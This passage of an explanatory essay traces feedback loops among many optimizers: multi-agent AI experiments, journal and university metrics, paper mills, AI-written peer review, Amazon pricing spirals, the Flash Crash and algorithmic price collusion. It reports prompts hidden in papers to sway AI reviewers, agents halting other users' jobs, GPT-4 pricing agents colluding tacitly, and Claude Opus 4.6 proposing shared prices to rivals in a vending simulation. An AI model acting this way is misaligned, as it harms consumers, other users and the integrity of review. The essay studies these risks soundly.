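Simple changes closed much of the gap. For the computing budget, a team leader told to rank jobs by value raised teams of four and eight above the single agent. In the clinic, stricter booking rules raised Opus 5 teams to 95.3 percent, but the single agent did not get those rules, so the comparison favors the team. For the group bookings, a check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1 percent of the runs that Opus 5 had failed. Rerunning them without the check fixed 45.5 percent.

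The experiments are limited because the researchers built the scenarios so that users' requests would clash, and did not check their AI judges against people. These judges decided whether an agent had consented or made something up, but the main scores came directly from the logs. Each agent also served a different user with different goals, so part of the gap may come from agents siding with their own users. But *CooperBench* (2026) found a gap even when agents shared a goal, as coding agents working together did much worse than one agent given the same total work.

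### Many optimizers compared with one

Many weak optimizers in a loop can behave exactly like one strong one. Eight banks with links of 0.1 have a loop gain of 1, and so does a single bank whose own last score feeds back at full strength. If the eight banks and the single bank all retrain without accounting for their effects, their scores follow the same path, even though none of the eight has a strong influence.

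Once the single bank notices the loop, it can stop the growth by changing one rule, because it controls everything that feeds back. It could also exploit the loop, as in the lending example, where the bank lowered its error by making customers more predictable. Retraining would not lead the eight banks to exploit the loop, but they would find it harder to stop the growth. One bank could halt the growth among eight by ignoring its data, but with twenty banks, thirteen would have to do so, and each would appear to forecast badly.

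The agent experiments make a different comparison, because the single agent in *Worse Together* was told to serve every user and saw all their requests. It resembles a competent planner much more than a strong optimizer of a bad measure. The results show that separate agents can achieve half or less of what a planner would, even when every request is reasonable. They are little evidence on whether many agents can do as much harm as one powerful agent with the wrong goal, because no experiment included such an agent and the worst outcomes were unfinished jobs and missed appointments.

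*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures more broadly. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should be competing, as sellers in a market should. The paper also lists seven conditions that can lead to such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and security weaknesses. The banks' loop is a case of destabilising dynamics. The agents with unread messages had an information asymmetry, and the ones that stopped other people's jobs were in conflict.

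Hammond and colleagues also argue that errors which are acceptable in one agent can compound in a network, and that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They consider Manheim's focus on over-optimization useful for some of these risks but too narrow to cover them all. The idle agents in the computing task support this view, because they did harm by optimizing too little, and a limit on how hard each one may optimize would not have helped.

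## Research metrics that feed one another: journals, universities, funders and rankings

In the bank example, lenders changed one another's data through the town they all served. Published papers link universities, journals and funders in a similar loop. Citations to a paper raise its journal's citation average. Hiring committees and grant panels treat the journal's name as a sign of the author's quality. Grants and citations lift the author's university in world rankings, and a higher rank attracts students and money. Universities then reward staff for the kinds of papers that rankings count. Although everyone in the loop wants good research, nearly all of them rely on numbers that others produced.

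### One well-cited paper, all the way round

A journal's average is its impact factor, which the data company Clarivate publishes every June. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula for the newest figure:

impact factor for 2025 = (citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

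A much-cited editorial adds to the numerator of a journal's impact factor but not to the denominator, so it raises the figure more than an equally cited article would. Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help choose journals for a citation index, and universities later began to judge people by it. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues found in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in Academic Review, Promotion, and Tenure Evaluations* (2019) that 40 percent of the research-intensive universities in their US and Canadian sample mentioned the impact factor or something close to it in their promotion rules, mostly with approval.

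Clarivate also sorts the journals in each field into quartiles. Its guide gives an example with ten journals, and the top four have impact factors of 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5. Suppose one of the two journals at 1.5 had 100 articles and 150 citations. One extra article with 20 citations would raise its impact factor to 1.7 (170 ÷ 101). The journal would move from joint third place to second, and from the second quartile to the top one. The journal at 1.6 would fall out of the top quartile although nothing about it had changed.

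The same article then counts for its author's university. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), from the British magazine of that name, combines 17 indicators. Grouped by kind, their weights are:

| Indicators | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reputation for teaching (15%) and research (18%), from a survey of academics | 33% |
| Four measures of how often others cite the university's papers | 30% |
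| Staff-to-student ratio and doctorates awarded | 12% |
| Income in total, from research grants and from industry | 10% |
| International students, staff and co-authors | 7.5% |
| Papers published per scholar | 5.5% |
| Patents that cite the university's research | 2% |

An article with 20 citations has about 13 times as many as a typical one in that field. If a university has 1,000 publications in five years, the minimum the ranking accepts, and they are cited at the world average, adding this article raises the university's average citation rate by 1.2 percent. At a university with 20,000 publications, the rise is 0.06 percent. The article may also count toward the measures of highly cited research (the top 10 percent worldwide), output per scholar and international collaboration. If it helps the author win a grant, two of the income measures rise as well.

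Reputation surveys probably aren't an independent check on university rankings. Bowman and Bastedo (2011), in *Anchoring Effects in World University Rankings*, found that a university's early published rank influenced the scores academics later gave it in these surveys. Reputation carries even more weight in the rival QS ranking, at just over 45 percent (Ross, 2026, *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*).

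A higher rank then brings a university more students and money. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that moving up one place in the U.S. News college ranking brought about 1 percent more applications. Success with funders also leads to more success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost the same, but the winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years.

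Most of these effects are small, and nobody seems to have measured how much a change grows or shrinks after one full pass through the loop. Unlike the banks' scores, university ranks cannot all rise. When one university climbs, another drops and has a reason to work harder on the same indicators. The whole group can therefore put ever more effort into them without changing its average rank.

### Buying papers and buying names

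Some universities paid researchers cash bonuses for publishing papers. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) studied these schemes at 100 Chinese universities in *Publish or Impoverish*. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000, and the highest was $165,000. In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying cash for papers and relying on paper counts to judge staff.

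The ban removed one payment, but the rankings still reward volume. In ShanghaiRanking's *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* for 2026, a Chinese university shares 24th place. It scores zero for Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals and the maximum, 100, for the number of papers it published in 2025. Some of those papers are surely excellent, since the university also does well on papers in *Nature* and *Science*, but its managers have an obvious reason to want more papers whether or not they pay cash for them.

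The Shanghai ranking also gives a fifth of its total to the number of Highly Cited Researchers a university employs. Clarivate compiles that list, starting from the most cited 1 percent of papers in each field and year. The published scores fit a square-root scale on which the leading university has 185 of these researchers. On that scale, a university's first highly cited researcher adds about 1.5 points to its total out of 100, while going from 60 to 61 adds about 0.1. A university with none therefore has the most to gain from hiring one or appearing to employ one.

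In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited researchers at other institutions about $72,000 a year for part-time posts, and asking them to add the university to their entry on the list of highly cited researchers. ShanghaiRanking now counts only a researcher's primary affiliation, which made the practice harder but did not end it. In 2023 the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended the chemist Rafael Luque without pay for 13 years for working with foreign institutions, including one in Riyadh, while he held a full-time post at Córdoba. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) defines a primary affiliation as the place where someone holds a permanent position and does most of their work. The company often asks the institutions to confirm it.

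Clarivate also removes people from the list over research integrity. It excluded about 300 candidates (4.5 percent) in 2021 and, by its own count, about 2,000 (23 percent) in 2024. According to *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025), by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, the company excluded 2,400 in 2025, of whom 432 had published implausibly many papers. The rise doesn't measure how fast misconduct grew, because it partly reflects tougher screening. In 2025 Clarivate began to apply its criteria to every field and region.

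The problem was worst in mathematics, which Clarivate left off the list in 2023 and 2024. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a small group can dominate the counts. Suppose ten colleagues each write two papers a year, and each paper cites everything the other nine wrote the year before. Every paper then collects 18 citations in its first year, nearly as many as the article that lifted a journal into the top quartile, and none of the references has to look odd on its own. Clarivate now screens the field's papers in advance. It keeps its thresholds secret to discourage gaming and does not review individual cases on request, so honest researchers who miss the list cannot find out why.

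Journals form rings too. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that Clarivate withheld impact factors from 20 journals in 2025, up from 17 in 2024 and four in 2023. Four of the 20 were penalized for citation stacking, in which journals inflate one another's figures. These numbers are tiny compared with the total of more than 20,000 journals, so either such rings are rare or only clumsy ones get caught.

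### Paper mills

Ranking managers and promotion committees usually ask for something modest, such as one more paper in an indexed journal. Together, those requests created a market for paper mills, businesses that mass-produce poor or invented research and sell places on the author list. In a survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, 46.7 percent said they had bought or sold papers, had others write papers for them, or written papers for others. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the trade so far, cites this survey.

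They began with *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors, either for accepting far more papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized than chance would explain, or for having their own submissions handled by other flagged editors. Those 45 handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. One group of them, active from 2020 to 2023, mostly sent their submissions to one another.

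Richardson and colleagues then followed a broker called ARDA, which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Index companies caught many of these journals. Scopus, the index behind the Times Higher Education ranking, removed a third of the Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5 percent of its journals overall. ARDA replaced the removed journals with new ones. A journal about HIV care carried an article on roasting hazelnuts, which suggests that hardly anyone read the papers.

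The number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions double every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15. If those rates held for a decade, the yearly number of suspected paper-mill products would grow a hundredfold and retractions eightfold. The rates won't hold forever, because the mills would run out of customers or journals. A more serious doubt is whether the data show growth in fraud or in detection. Volunteers found most of the suspected papers by looking for copied images and odd phrases, and more searching finds more fraud even if the amount of fraud is constant. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have existed. They also think most of it remains undetected, and The New York Times (2025) reported their estimate that the true number may be 100 times what they identified.

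Paper mills complicate the idea of harm from mild optimizers because a mill optimizes hard for one bad measure, publication in indexed journals. Yet mills would not exist without the thousands of hospitals and universities that each use this measure lightly. These institutions did not want fake papers, but they accepted publication as proof of research and left the checking to others. The mills therefore needed only a few corrupt editors to get fake papers into those journals.

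### AI-written papers and AI-written reviews

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers judge a submission, to stop bad papers before they enter the loop. AI now writes a good part of both the papers and the reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, examined the submissions and reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It classed 1 percent of the papers as entirely AI-written and another 9 percent or so as more than half AI-written. It also flagged 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, a figure that *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites as a sign of strain.

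A detector can be wrong, so *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the detector's labels with complaints from authors about their reviews. It found 58 cases where authors said a specific review was AI-written. The detector had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. This is decent support for the detector's labels, though some authors may have run a detector before they complained. In one case the reviewer admitted to using ChatGPT.

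The paper also found that AI-written reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. The difference was moderate overall, about a third of a standard deviation when only the criticisms and questions counted, and almost nothing in some areas. The similarity still matters for the averaging formula, because ICLR papers received about four reviews each, and if the AI-written ones were distributed at random, roughly a fifth of papers got at least two. When two reviews agree, an editor may therefore have something closer to one opinion than two.

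AI can also affect which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that papers near the acceptance line at ICLR 2024 were 4.9 percentage points more likely to get in if they had an AI-assisted review. At another large conference, ICML 2025, some authors tried to influence the outcome by hiding instructions in their papers that told AI reviewers to give favourable scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) calls the contest an adversarial co-evolution.

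None of this makes AI a worse reviewer than a tired human, and AI can help people review. In a randomized trial on about 20,000 reviews at ICLR's 2025 meeting, an AI system pointed out vague or mistaken remarks in reviewers' drafts, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The reviewers remained responsible for their own judgements. The greater danger arises if both papers and reviews take almost no effort to produce, because publication in a reviewed journal then carries less information, and so does every metric based on it.

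### What the numbers still get right

The obvious alternative to metrics, the judgement of senior people, also has a poor record. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied a Spanish system that assigned evaluators to promotion committees by lottery. A candidate's chances rose by about half if the draw put a co-author or former supervisor on the committee. Some of that advantage may come from evaluators knowing the candidate's work well, but candidates promoted with the help of these ties did worse research afterwards.

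Citation counts can help scientists whom an old-boy network would tend to overlook. Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024), in *Measuring Science*, studied the first large citation index, which appeared in the 1960s. For technical reasons it covered only some journals and years, so employers could see some of a scientist's citations but not others. Visible citations predicted who moved to a better department much more strongly than invisible ones. Highly cited scientists in obscure departments and members of minorities gained most. The index also affected promotions and grants, which made it one of the first links in the modern loop of research metrics.

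Metrics seem to work best for large groups. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Agreement between Metrics and Peer Review in the UK REF*, compared citation measures with expert panels in Britain's national research assessment. The two agreed well for whole institutions in physics, clinical medicine and public health, and less well in many other fields. Luck and small citation rings average out across thousands of papers, as in the averaging formula, but not across the twelve papers of a single candidate.

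Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study, checks the goal much more directly. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 showed a clear effect in the same direction. Across all 21, the average effect was about half the original size, so publication in the most prestigious journals did not guarantee that a result would hold up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap barely changed after the failed replications were published. Research methods can get worse without fraud. In Smaldino and McElreath's model of competing laboratories, selection for output alone makes methods sloppier.

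Retraction is slow, but it does reach scientists who score well on citation metrics. In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) found that 3.3 percent of the roughly 217,000 scientists with the highest career-long citation impact had at least one retracted paper. Those scientists published more and cited themselves more than those without retractions. Some retractions follow honest mistakes, and many bad papers are never retracted, so the figure is a poor measure of how many top scientists cheat. Journals had retracted only 34 percent of the 2,213 papers with duplicated images that Richardson and colleagues collected.

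### Who can change alone

Two agreements are meant to weaken the loop. DORA, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013), recommends that institutions not use impact factors to judge individual papers or people. More than 700 organizations have now signed the 2022 agreement that led to CoARA, the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment. They promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and to keep university rankings out of the assessment of researchers.

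A department that follows DORA when others don't may even benefit. If journal names mislead, committees that read the papers can hire good people whom rivals undervalue, as employers did with the hidden stars in the citation index. But its doctoral students will need jobs at places that still look at journal names, and the university's rank still depends on citations. An institution can therefore sign DORA and change its forms while its young researchers remain under the same pressure. Evidence that DORA has changed who gets hired is thin. The promotion documents that McKiernan and colleagues read came from several years after the declaration. CoARA tries to solve the problem of acting alone by having many organizations change at the same time, but it gives members five years to complete a first round of reform, so its record is still mostly action plans.

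Leaving a ranking is easier for universities that are already famous. Utrecht University dropped out of the Times Higher Education ranking in 2023, the University of Zurich followed in 2024, and Sorbonne University announced in 2025 that it would leave. When Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data to U.S. News in 1995, the magazine put it in the bottom quarter of its category. No university can really leave the Shanghai ranking, which uses outside data on prizes and papers, along with Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers.

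Funders can stop counting papers more easily, because they hand out money and do not compete for rank. An agency that reads only an applicant's five best papers loses nothing if other agencies keep counting, and it stops rewarding applicants for a sixth. Britain's national assessment has capped the number of papers per researcher and told its panels to ignore impact factors. Like the cap on the exam score, a cap on papers limits the reward for producing more, but it also makes each paper that counts more valuable, which increases the incentive to fake one.

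The companies that run the indexes can also act alone, and their decisions affect everyone at once. After Clarivate put the large journal *Heliyon* on hold, the publisher audited it and retracted more than 650 papers, and Clarivate then lifted the hold, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. But Scopus and Clarivate's index each remove only about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish paper-mill products. In 2025 Clarivate also stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers in the impact factor. This changed the impact factors of only 1 percent of journals, because most of the papers that should be retracted have not been.

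## Trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another

Pricing software reads its rivals' prices directly, so the effects of a price change can come back to it within a day or a fraction of a second, whereas the effects of a university's new hiring rules take years to come back through citations and rankings. Each pricing program may follow a simple rule that looks harmless on its own, such as staying slightly cheaper than a competitor. Together, such rules can send prices to absurd levels or keep them a little too high for years.

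### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

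Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, the loop gain. At that rate a price doubles about every three rounds, and a $100 price passes $1 million after 39 rounds. Eisen's figures fit this rule almost perfectly. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million on the first day and peaked at $23,698,655.93 ten rounds later, on 18 April.

Both rules made business sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to price it slightly below the other sellers. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have it and relied on its good customer ratings, so it charged enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would have changed the price once and stopped. If bordeebook had added 0.1 percent instead of 27 percent, the loop gain would have been just below 1 and the price would have drifted down. If both sellers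 had undercut each other by 0.17 percent, the price would have halved in about 204 rounds.

According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the spiral ended when profnath noticed. Its price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's price. So bordeebook's program was still using the same rule, and if profnath had returned to its old one, the price would have passed $1 million again within 38 rounds.

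Manheim mentions the case alongside his threshold model, but this loop had no hidden threshold, and a price ceiling in either program would have stopped it. The damage was trivial because buyers could ignore both offers and buy a used copy. Manheim also notes that readers of Eisen's post suggested exploiting such programs by posting false low prices for them to copy.

Price jumps on Amazon matter more when the goods are basic. The Markup, a technology news outlet, reported that during the pandemic the price of black beans there rose from $3.17 to $24.50 and the price of some flour rose from $22 to $110. Shortages probably explain part of these increases, and we can't tell from the prices alone how much the sellers' software added.

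### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), presents the joint findings of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the sale was a hedge for shares the company owned. The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. It aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or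 time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They never hold much for long, so they soon began to sell too. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect. The rapid trading made the market look busy when few buyers wanted to keep their contracts.

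Suppose other traders exchange 30,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total volume, including its own sales. Its sales settle at about 3,000 a minute. If fast traders pass on each contract it sells five more times, those trades also count as volume, and its sales settle at nearly 5,900. The loop gain, meaning the number of extra sales each sale causes in the next minute, is 0.09 times the number of times each contract changes hands. At twelve times, the gain is 1.08, so sales would grow without limit.

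By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders in the E-mini had fallen below 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. But many individual shares and funds kept falling, because there were almost no buyers for automatic orders to sell at a loss. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

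### Who did what on 6 May

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. It picks out traders who bought and sold all day but held little, and classes the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up 34 percent of trading volume on the first three days and 29 percent on 6 May.

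Together the 16 high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Traders who probably bought futures and sold the matching shares took most of the difference, which would have spread the fall from futures to shares. The fast traders' response to price changes was statistically the same during the crash as on the days before. They held little and sold quickly, as usual, which was safe only while others were willing to hold contracts for longer. Slides on the study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, cite a survey in which over 80 percent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed reliance on computers and high-frequency trading, but conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

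The exchange also rejected the idea that one seller was to blame. In its response, reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of volume while the program ran. But these percentages are a weak defence if much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another. All the intermediaries together were willing to hold fewer than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000.

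Researchers still disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but a 2016 study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between the futures and the main S&P 500 fund broke down during the crash.

The trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. US authorities said his large sell orders had contributed to the order imbalance during the 2010 flash crash. Other programs used the order book to estimate supply, and he exploited this, so the crash was partly adversarial Goodhart. Still, his orders could have done little without many programs reacting to them, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash.

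### What speed improves, and what pauses do

Automated trading has benefits. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the New York Stock Exchange's staggered switch to automatic price quotes in 2003 to separate the effect of the software from other changes. For large companies' shares, more algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices that investors pay every time they trade. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that high-frequency traders on Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, so prices corrected faster.

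These studies mostly describe ordinary conditions. A market can be cheaper to trade in on nearly every day and still be fragile on a few, and the spread would be a poor indicator of that fragility.

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that paused trading in E-mini futures in 2010 checked for waiting orders that would move the price more than 6 index points if they executed. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through, and an auction then set the restarting price. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the day's low came at the moment of the pause. A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing fits the view that willing buyers existed and needed a few seconds to arrive. The breaker added slack to a tightly coupled market, but it covered only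 the futures, and the worst prices in individual shares came after the pause.

US exchanges later gave each share its own moving price band, with a five-minute halt if the price stays at the edge of the band. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products on 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling. The halts left traders without some of the prices they needed to value funds that held hundreds of shares, and some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings.

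A circuit breaker can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator withdrew it. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before they get locked in. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect", and in the model volatility rises sharply as the price nears the limit.

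In March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers in the United States halted trading four times in eight trading days. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, but on some of those days shares kept falling because the pandemic was real news. Pauses seem to help most with falls caused by a temporary lack of buyers, and they do little to stop falls caused by bad news.

### Programs that learn not to undercut

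A price that settles 20 percent too high is harder to notice than a runaway price, because the market can look healthy and the sellers have no reason to complain.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that each let a program set its price. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could set, given both firms' prices in the previous round, and updated one entry after each round. With 15 possible prices for each firm, each table had 3,375 entries. The programs tried prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated profit. They had no instructions to cooperate and could not send each other messages.

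In the main setting a product costs $1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. The programs usually settled on prices between these two and earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make. At 85 percent of that extra profit, each firm earns about 44 percent more than under competition. With mid-range learning settings, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle.

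Prices stayed high because the programs learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices, then return gradually to high ones. If both firms charge the monopoly price and one drops to $1.66, its profit rises by about 22 percent for that round. If the rival reacts and both then spend a single round at the competitive price, each earns about a third less than at the monopoly price, which more than cancels the gain.

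Calvano and colleagues checked that the high prices depended on the programs punishing price cuts. When they made the programs give little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and about 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding prices to the allowed values. Programs without memory of past prices also gained little. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still well above the competitive level.

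Two firms that each maximized only their own profit came close to what a single owner of both would choose. Each firm's program learned by trial and error what was profitable against the other, without searching for a joint plan.

Whether pricing programs collude depends on the details. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that such programs can collude even when they cannot observe each other reliably, though a chance drop in demand can then set off a price war. *Algorithmic Collusion and Price Discrimination* (2024) argues that when competing programs use more data, they collude less and the industry's profits fall. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the Q-learning program and saw no immediate reason for alarm, partly because it learns slowly. At one price change an hour, 850,000 rounds take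 97 years. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue but note that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulated market before using it.

### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to report price changes, so researchers can track every station's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study pricing software that became widely available there in 2017.

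The researchers could not see which fuel stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

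Stations that expect higher profits may be the ones that buy software, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this problem, the economists predicted each station's choice from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, since head offices may subsidize new technology. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where all of them adopted but did not rise where only some did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, 40 percent is about 3 cents. An earlier version, circulated by Assad and her colleagues in 2020, had lower figures of 9 percent on average and 28 percent where there were two stations and both adopted.

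Stations without local rivals gained little or nothing from adopting the software. If it raised margins by predicting demand better, rather than by weakening competition, those stations should have gained too. After adoption, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

Fast price matching is enough to discourage price cuts. Suppose two petrol stations equally share sales of 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, so each earns $400. If one cuts its price by a cent, it takes all the sales and earns $700 a day until the other matches, after which each earns $350. If matching takes a week, the cut gains $2,100 before it starts to cost $50 a day. If matching takes five minutes, the cut gains about $1, and the station is worse off by the end of the day. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023)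 show in a model that such automatic responses can push prices above the competitive level even without the learned punishments that economists call collusion.

The German study is the best evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but it has limits. Adoption of the pricing software is inferred, and the data do not show whether rival stations used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. If rivals share a program that pools their data, the program itself may coordinate their prices. If they use separate programs, the danger comes from how the programs react to each other, which is harder to regulate.

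### Language models as sellers and traders

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, which already have general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of two-firm market as Calvano and colleagues, for 300 rounds. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level, and small differences in their instructions affected how far above. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability than when they reminded the agents that lower prices usually lead to more sales. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. A manager could easily write the warning about profitability without thinking about rivals.

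Models newer than GPT-4 have gone further when they could communicate. In early 2026, the company Andon Labs tested agents that ran competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals, and they raised theirs. This is an ordinary cartel, which existing law forbids, and investigators can read the messages it leaves, whereas agents that raise prices without communicating leave no such record.

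Similar effects appear in simulated financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let learning programs trade on private information about an asset's value. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of their information. In some conditions, they kept their profits high by punishing aggressive trading, much like the simulated sellers. In others, the profits came from a shared flaw in how the programs learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped making such trades for good, and since all the programs did this, none cut into the others' profits. Because the flaw is profitable, no trading firm would have a reason to fix it.

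Language models may also make markets calmer. In the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in place of people in classic experiments on herding, where traders ignore their own information and copy earlier traders. The models relied on their own information more than people do, although they herded when the researchers steered them toward maximizing profit. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that models stick closely to the strategy in their instructions, and warned that similar instructions could make many agents act alike.

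In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also considered whether an autonomous program might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations of markets far smaller and simpler than real ones.

### Rules on pricing algorithms

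Competition law mainly punishes agreements. Clark and Ershov explain that, under most countries' laws in 2023, a firm that independently adopted pricing software broke no rule, even if prices rose as a result. Cases therefore focus on software that several firms use. By 2023, tenants had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose program recommends rents to American landlords, and other plaintiffs had sued hotel operators in Las Vegas.

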